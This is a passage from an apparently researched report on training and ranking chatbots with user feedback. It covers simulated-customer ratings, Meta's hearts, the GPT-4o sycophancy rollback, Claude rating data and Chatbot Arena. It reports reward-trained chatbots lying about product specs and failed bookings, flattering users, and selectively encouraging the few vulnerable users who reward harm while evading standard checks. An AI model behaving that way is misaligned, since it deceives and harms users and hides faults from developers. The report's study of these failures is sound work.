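- Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

One experiment trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from an AI model that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In a second version of the training, the simulated customer found out whether the purchase met its requirement before giving a rating, and both satisfaction and utility rose.

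Liang and colleagues also had 200 people use chatbots trained each way. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again once the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
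| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the one trained in hindsight got almost the same immediate ratings, so an A/B test on those ratings would have given a developer no reason to choose the better one. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility only for the chatbot trained in hindsight. Training on immediate ratings seems to have weakened their correlation with utility.

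Deception was unusually easy in this setting because the customer couldn't look up a specification or read a review, as real shoppers often can. But much of what people ask a chatbot is harder to check than claims about a product.

### Training on users' own reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. In other tasks, the simulated users rewarded a chatbot for supporting harmful plans or extreme opinions, and it learned to do so.

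In conversations about personal problems, the researchers made most users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from details in their messages and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with almost everyone else. A developer who looked at average ratings or read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect it either.

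Vulnerable users would be harder to identify in real life than in this experiment, where an AI model wrote their background stories and was told to make them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers also chose tasks in which they expected problems. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often a deployed chatbot would behave this way, but it does show that ratings can teach a model harmful behavior even when most users' ratings aren't misleading.

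Meta has tested this kind of training on real users, and the results were much milder. Han and colleagues randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of their three versions of the model, which differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts.

| Outcome | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
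| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase of 28% is convincing, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies did not get longer, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

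Some of the changes clearly made the chatbot worse. It might respond to a simple hello by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The cause was a confounder in the training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because pleasant conversations tend to end with both a goodbye and a heart. The reward model picked up the correlation, and training then produced more goodbyes, including in conversations that hadn't been pleasant or hadn't really started. Hearts still increased overall, so the mistake didn't show up as a fall in the rating.

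The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score comes from the reward model trained on annotators' choices. The fall shows that users' reactions conflicted with annotators' preferences, but not necessarily that the answers became less accurate or useful. Han and colleagues had no answer key for these conversations and didn't follow up with the users to see whether the advice had worked.

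### What else the developer rewards

Meta's chatbot might have changed much more if hearts had been its only reward. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model for hearts gave low scores even to justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to correct the problem. The rewards other than hearts limited the damage, but scores for both helpfulness and safety still fell.

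Grading against an answer key is a stronger safeguard, because a pleasant manner can't raise the score of a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of predicted approval, its accuracy improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. They used the same kind of model and training method as in their main experiment, so the reward itself accounts for much of the problem there.

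Where there is no answer key, developers increasingly use AI judges with written criteria. This removes the human rater, but the wording of the criteria can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric for the same value.

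After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, when training ended. Supportiveness had the largest effect, with a gap of 6 points.

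These effects are small, even though the researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. A developer can also read a rubric before training and delete an instruction for the judge to let mistakes pass. It is much harder to find and remove the same preference from a million heart ratings.

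## Thumbs ratings in deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings. The model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case alone how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Data from other companies' assistants give a better idea of what thumbs ratings contain and who gives them.

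### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI builds each major update from many small changes to training, which it tests separately and then combines. According to OpenAI, the April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The chatbot's memory also contributed in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy in general.

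Testing each change separately can easily miss a problem like this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. With any one change, the honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favour it.

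The combined model also generally scored well on OpenAI's test datasets before launch, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI followed the users' ratings rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

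The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's monitoring that weekend included user feedback, so users may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it. The company learns far more from a user who writes that the chatbot has started praising everything than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

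OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison in which only the thumbs reward changed. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of cause, because its three models differed only in the weight given to hearts. The GPT-4o case is more useful as evidence about testing, because real users gave good ratings to a model with a fault that OpenAI considered serious a few days later.

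OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and let some users try new models early. In its first statement, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

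Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help if people grow tired of flattery, much as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to like the warmer chatbots less over a month. But it still relies on users' satisfaction, so it won't help much with bad advice if the user never finds out that the advice was bad.

### What Claude's users liked

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, which allowed Sharma and colleagues (2026) to compare ratings with what had happened in the conversations. For this comparison, they sampled 563,612 interactions with Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

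Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from none to severe on three kinds of disempowerment risk. Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion, their value judgements by ruling on who was right, or their actions by writing their messages to a partner.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. The share was again above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs. Researchers often recognise these last two kinds of harm by the user's expressions of regret.

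The difference makes sense if people rate conversations based on what they know at the time. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the study found users who had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent angry messages because of these beliefs. Most of them showed no regret. But users who had sent a message drafted by Claude and seen it go badly knew that something had gone wrong. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study similarly lowered their ratings after learning that a television didn't have the feature they wanted.

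However, the regret result is partly an artifact of the method. The classifier can only detect regret that a user expresses in the conversation, and a user who writes "I regretted it instantly" is already complaining, so the thumbs-down may just repeat the complaint.

The comparison has other limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues point out:

- The vote applies to the whole conversation. Someone may have liked a useful explanation near the start and hardly noticed the doubtful advice that followed.
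- There is no counterfactual. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that challenged their belief, and it might have got a thumbs-up too.
- The raters chose to vote, so they may differ from other users.

The timing of the votes could also explain part of the gap. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 74% of rated interactions in the last three months of 2024 and about 83% from June to October 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared the risky conversations with a single average for all 14 months, so the risky ones would look somewhat better liked just because more of them were recent. The monthly thumbs-up share never exceeded 83.7%, so timing alone could explain a gap of at most about 4 percentage points.

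The rise in thumbs-up ratings may mean that Claude improved. But software development also made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about. A developer who saw only the rising average couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the mix of users and conversations had changed.

The researchers also checked whether subjects became more popular in the months when conversations about them were riskier. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users want riskier conversations, because two quantities that both rise over a year will correlate strongly whatever the reason. The researchers also note that this pattern could appear even if users disliked riskier conversations in every subject, as long as they disliked them less in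 some subjects than in others.

A conversation with "disempowerment potential" may not have harmed anyone. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message and likes the result may have got what they wanted, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a real wish to hand over some decisions. In that case, the ratings might fairly measure how well the response met the person's wishes, even if researchers worry about the later effect.

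Severe cases are also rare. In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Rare cases can also affect training. Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. But Anthropic's standard reward model showed no clear preference for disempowering replies, so the ratings may not reflect what Claude learns.

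### Who clicks the buttons

Most users never rate a response, even when they use an assistant regularly at work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a chatbot built into the software that Google's developers use to write code. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, these developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of the chatbot's responses (0.6% of turns), in about 120 conversations (2%).

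That is roughly one vote for every two developers over nine weeks. The researchers attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The sample also leaves out people who tried the chatbot a few times and gave up, and who probably had a lower opinion of it.

Nam and colleagues instead looked for opinions in what developers typed, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to classify each follow-up message as positive, negative or neutral. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% were positive, so this method yielded an opinion 13 times as often as the buttons did. In a check of 150 messages, the model's label matched the researchers' own in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%, after the researchers stopped the model from treating pasted error messages as signs of anger.

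Typed messages and thumbs votes seem to measure something similar. They tended to agree, though only 32 responses had both a vote and a clearly positive or negative follow-up message. Developers whose messages were more negative one month were slightly less likely to use the chatbot the next, with a correlation of 0.15. These results don't show that the developers judged the answers correctly. The researchers point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

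Still, some of these messages contain information that an immediate vote can't. One developer thanked the chatbot for a suggestion that fixed a build error. The developer had tried the code, so the praise was evidence that it worked.

### Reactions that users keep to themselves

Most users leave no rating. To find out what they think, researchers can ask people to record their reactions as they chat. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 AI models about tasks of their own choice, without telling them which model. Participants wrote notes, hidden from the model, on why they sent a message and what they thought of the response. The dataset has 10,174 notes from 2,155 conversations.

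People approved of the response in 72.2% of the reactions and were partly satisfied in another 3.4%. The rest were complaints about relevance (11.9%), style (6.4%) or scope (6.1%). None of these categories is specifically about factual errors, so the figures don't show how often people noticed one. Approval rose from 67% of reactions early in a conversation to 79% later. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the responses get closer to what the user wants, but dissatisfied people may also have ended their conversations sooner.

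The proportion of positive reactions depends heavily on how researchers collect them.

| Assistant | Type of reaction | Share that was positive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Thumbs votes | 80% |
| 20 models in ThoughtTrace | Private notes | 72% |
| Google's coding chatbot | Typed messages that expressed an opinion | About 13% |

The assistants, tasks and users all differ, so the table can't show which assistant people liked best. The typed messages don't establish that Google's developers disliked their chatbot, because people who are happy with an answer often carry on working without saying so, while those who want something fixed have to ask.

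Many dissatisfied people also say nothing. In the same ThoughtTrace conversations, the researchers found about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the private notes but only 450 in the messages. In one example, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference, and the chatbot gave a checklist that the traveller privately found generic. The traveller didn't complain and only asked for a more structured breakdown, so a developer reading the conversation could easily have thought that the traveller liked the checklist.

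AI models are not good at guessing people's reactions from a conversation. Jin and colleagues asked three leading models to do this, giving them the user's next message where there was one. On a scale from 1 (no overlap with the person's own note) to 5 (full overlap), the guesses averaged 2.54. However, the participants may have behaved unusually because they were paid, had ten minutes per task, and had to write down their reactions, which can make those reactions stronger.

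Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested more directly whether dissatisfaction shows up in text. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a response, and the task was to identify those messages. The scores below are roughly the share of selected messages that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

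| What the system saw | BERT-small, a small trained model | GPT-5.1, without examples | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's response | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Both of these | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

All of these scores beat guessing, but none is high. The evidence is also mixed on whether users' messages add information. GPT-5.1 did better with the user's message than with ChatGPT's response, while BERT-small did about equally well with either. The outlier detector, which looks for text unlike the rest, needed data on how the user's messages had changed. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then replied "SHORTER". On its own, the word could be an ordinary instruction, but after the longer request it looks more like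 impatience.

With so few conversations, the differences between methods are uncertain. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and the test data, so BERT-small may have learned something about particular users or topics. The safest conclusion is that a model can't reliably detect a user's dissatisfaction from a chat. A vote therefore gives developers information that the conversation often doesn't.

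### Whether users know something that models don't

Liu, Zhang and Choi found users' written feedback too noisy to help much in improving answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement in answers.

Researchers took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, each with a single error. It swapped cause and effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or reversed a condition. In one example, it removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive users, so the command would delete every account. For each error, the model also wrote a message, as if from a user, explaining how to fix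 it.

Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without that message. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained. The table shows how often an AI judge found that the revised answer dealt with the problem.

| Test | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
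| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the weaker one. Models unsurprisingly fix more errors when someone explains how, but the result also shows that these models couldn't find all the errors alone.

The results for real complaints are harder to interpret. Since there was no answer key, the judge checked whether the revision addressed the complaint, not whether the complaint was right. A model that gave in to a mistaken user could therefore count as a success. The researchers had removed complaints that reflected personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, but some users' confident factual mistakes might have remained. The judge also agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than chance on these conversations (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the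 planted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better overall. In the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only when it had feedback, the judge preferred the correct revision 54.6% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real complaints. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that feedback was nearly useless or even harmful.

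The researchers suggest that AI judges miss the errors that AI models can't fix themselves and give too much credit for changes in style. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, while those made with feedback changed more of the content. Human raters have a similar weakness. Hosking and colleagues found that workers missed more errors in assertive answers.

But the paper's title is too strong in its claim that models can't detect what users notice. When the judge compared each original answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original in 97% to 99% of cases, so it could usually detect the error when nothing else had changed. Gemini 3 Flash also fixed 86% of the planted errors without any help. A more careful claim would be that models often overlook errors when there are other differences, and that a user's comment can help them find the errors.

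These experiments used written feedback, which contains much more information than a vote. In one version, closer to a thumbs-down, the model was told only that something was wrong. This raised the success rate by 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 10 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are small, but they probably understate the value of a real thumbs-down, which can also help a company decide which answers to look at among millions of conversations. The experiment didn't measure that benefit because every answer in it contained an error.

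The private notes in ThoughtTrace provide some further evidence that users' reactions are useful. Jin and colleagues used the notes to rewrite responses that people had disliked, then trained a small model to prefer the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, this model won 48.1% of comparisons after an adjustment for style. A model trained on rewrites based only on users' messages won 43.6%, and the original model won 22.5%. The notes contained more than twice as many cases of dissatisfaction as the messages, so the first model's lead over the second may come from having more examples rather than better ones. Arena-Hard was also designed to match human preferences, so it is better at measuring whether people would like the answers than whether the answers are right.

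### Why a thumbs-down may tell developers more

A user can tell that an answer is bad by noticing one error, but would have to check everything that matters to know that it's good. Answers with a thumbs-up therefore include some with mistakes that nobody noticed.

Suppose 100 people each get an answer and vote on it. Twenty of the answers are wrong, and users notice and vote down half of these. They also vote down 5% of the right answers, perhaps because of the tone.

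| Vote | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Thumbs-up | 10 | 76 | 12% |

Without any votes, a developer would expect 20% of the answers to be wrong. A thumbs-down raises the chance that an answer is wrong to 71%, while a thumbs-up lowers it only to 12%. This fits OpenAI's remark that the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong".

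The advantage depends on users rarely voting down good answers. If they also vote down every right answer that contradicts them, and 20 right answers get a thumbs-down as a result, only 10 of the 30 answers with a thumbs-down are wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* provides some evidence that this happens, since disagreement raised complaints by more than errors did. A developer who treats every thumbs-down as a sign of low quality may teach the model to stop correcting people.

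A thumbs-up can be more informative than a thumbs-down. Suppose programmers vote on 100 coding answers, 20 of which are wrong. They run the code before voting and vote down 19 of the wrong answers, but they also vote down 16 of the right ones because they dislike the style. Only one of the 65 answers with a thumbs-up is wrong, so a thumbs-up almost always means the code works. About half of the 35 answers with a thumbs-down are wrong.

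Most assistants, however, ask for a vote before the user has tested the response. Positive reactions to Meta AI seem to contain little information about correctness. Han and colleagues found that some responses that had received a heart were factual answers that appeared correct. But the reward model they trained on hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful only for improving tone or style.

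A thumbs-down may be better than a positive reaction at pointing to errors, but it doesn't seem to be much better at predicting whether someone will come back. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point rise in a new user's share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. The size of that association falls between those for thumbs-up and hearts.

Replacing preference ratings with single votes may also lose less information than one might expect. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired responses and kept only one response from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from comparisons that annotators had already made, so they didn't contain the differences in leniency and expectations that affect real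 votes. They also covered every pair in the dataset, whereas the Google developers voted on fewer than 1% of responses.

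## Public leaderboards built from users' votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. It began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its ranking of models became one of the most cited in the field. Because users compare two answers rather than rating a single one with a thumbs button, their votes should avoid some of the faults that service researchers found in satisfaction ratings.

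### How votes become a ranking

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site works:

1. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models, labelled A and B.
2. The visitor reads the answers side by side, continues the conversation if they can't decide, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the models' names.
3. The operators discard conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer.
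4. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, which gives each model a strength score. Two models that never met can still be compared through shared opponents. The operators also correct for showing some pairs more often than others.
5. They calculate a margin of error for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are clearly higher, so several models can share a rank.

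By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. The founders expected most of these voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose tastes and questions may differ from those of other users.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. These "experts" didn't know which model wrote which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine.

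| Result | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with each expert | 73% and 78% | 74% and 83% |
| The two experts agreed with each other | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, by visitors' votes | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, by each expert's votes | 89% and 87% | 83% and 89% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. They think visitors agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Most disagreements between experts arose because the prompt had no correct answer.

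Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Leaving ties aside, a visitor and an expert who voted independently, but favoured GPT-4-Turbo as often as these people did, would have agreed 67% to 75% of the time. Actual agreement ranged from 2 percentage points below the rate expected from independent voting to 12 points above it. A single vote therefore seems to be a weak guide to which answer a fact-checker would prefer.

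Visitors and experts agreed more on the ranking. Both groups put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of its two opponents, although visitors gave it a smaller lead. This was an easy test, since the models were far apart, but random mistakes do average out over thousands of battles. A model could still gain an advantage that doesn't average out if voters consistently favoured its answers for being long and well formatted.

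### Style control

In August 2024 the operators, then a research organisation called LMSYS, tried to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their solution, which was to add length and formatting to the regression that produces the scores:

A's log-odds of winning = (A's strength − B's strength) + length effect × length difference + formatting effects × formatting differences

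Log-odds express a probability, with 0 meaning an even chance. The formatting terms cover headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. It then normalised these numbers and estimated the strengths and the style effects together. The resulting strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and formatted alike.

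Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the normalised differences are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would beat it about 56% of the time.

When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while the latest version of ChatGPT stayed first. The rankings depend on which style features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone.

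The regression has no term for tone, agreement with the voter or factual accuracy, so a short, plain answer that is confidently wrong keeps any advantage it gains from sounding confident. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which the operators published later under their new name, LMArena, extends the method to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. The extended method still doesn't account for agreement, because a model can endorse a bad plan in a neutral tone. Cheng and colleagues found that replies taking the user's side got higher ratings whether they sounded warm or machine-like.

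Style control can also remove real quality from the scores. The length effect reflects how much better a model does when it writes more than its opponent. Suppose its longer answers win because they include the deadline for claiming a refund, which the shorter ones leave out. The regression will attribute those wins to length, and models that are usually thorough will lose points. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. It acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Arena, as the site is now called, gives a similar warning about positive tone.

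A model that drops ten places under style control may have been padding its answers, or its answers may have been more complete than its rivals'. The votes don't show which, because voters weren't asked why they preferred an answer.

### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard. The version that people could download was a different one. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had described the experimental version as optimised for "conversationality", and that the site didn't specifically forbid customised versions.

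*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (The Decoder) reports that the experimental version fell only to fifth with style control, while the standard version ranked 32nd. This suggests that voters liked something about the experimental version besides the length and formatting of its responses.

In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the standard version to the site. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast, also quoted by Willison, that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning.

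The ranking misled anyone who chose the downloadable model because of it, but the experimental version didn't necessarily give worse answers. Tuning for conversation may have brought its answers closer to what visitors wanted, and the ranks alone don't show whether it or the standard version was more accurate.

### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer could see each version's score and publish only the best. Even if all the versions were equally good, the published score would tend to be too high, because the developer would be picking the luckiest version.

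Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlapped and that any developer could test several versions, as long as the site had capacity. LMArena estimated that private testing would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the site's chess-style scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the time instead of 50%. LMArena also rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores themselves.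 *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena is probably right that luck matters less over time, since new votes on the published model will correct a lucky score. Its point about overlapping margins is weaker, because Singh and colleagues' objection was that a developer can pick whichever score was pushed up by noise.

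New votes won't correct the other effect of choosing among many versions. If the 27 versions differed in how much they flattered people, choosing by votes would have favoured the more flattering ones, and later voters with the same tastes would have confirmed the choice. This would be a mild form of the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied, with whole models in place of single responses. LMArena argues that any sizeable boost must come from real improvements and that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if the best model is the one people like most.

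### The rankings in late 2026

LMArena shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). The company therefore has a strong commercial interest in developers continuing to care about its rankings.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models, except for some that must be released within two weeks. For those, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ, so a repeat of the Llama 4 episode would break the rules.

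Developers can still test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. If they later release a model tested this way, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with much of the problem of luck, but Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation to publish every score, including those of private versions.

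Arena now also ranks models separately for many kinds of work, including coding, search, document analysis and prompts related to particular occupations. An overall ranking can hide large differences between tasks. In an early test by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of those about films. An AI model, rather than users, judged these answers. Each topic had only 30 prompts, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

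LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes the expert leaderboard, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Since the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, these voters should be able to judge more of the content than most visitors. They may still like flattery, and an expert who asks about a subject outside their field has as much difficulty judging the answers as anyone else.

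Arena's newest rankings rely less on preferences. Its Agent Arena evaluates models that carry out tasks with software tools, using signals that include task completion and tool use, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Task completion is closer to an independent measure of quality than user preference is, though that depends largely on who decides whether the task is finished.

### Vote rankings and answer keys

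Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, each with a different share of examples from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, which is designed to predict votes, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with an answer key. In Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares answers to 500 prompts from the site, and the resulting rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from visitors' votes.

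| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard isn't the live site and has no human voters. That is a good reason not to use the table to predict leaderboard scores, but the two measures still moved in opposite directions.

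The higher win rate may still reflect more useful replies. MMLU tests whether a model can pick the right option, so it could miss an improvement in answering vague requests. Examples from real conversations could teach a model to answer such requests well without adding to its knowledge. The results are consistent with replies that better fit what users need, a more pleasing style, or both.

*Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. This finding may not apply to public leaderboards, because the people who vote on them may prefer different answers than AI judges do.

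Votes do reflect large improvements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, estimate from Chatbot Arena's votes that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Models became much better at mathematics, coding and exam questions over the same period, so votes and tests with answer keys both show the improvement. The two are more likely to rank models differently when the models are similar in ability, because a modest advantage in style can then decide which one ranks higher in the votes.

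### What comparing two answers fixes

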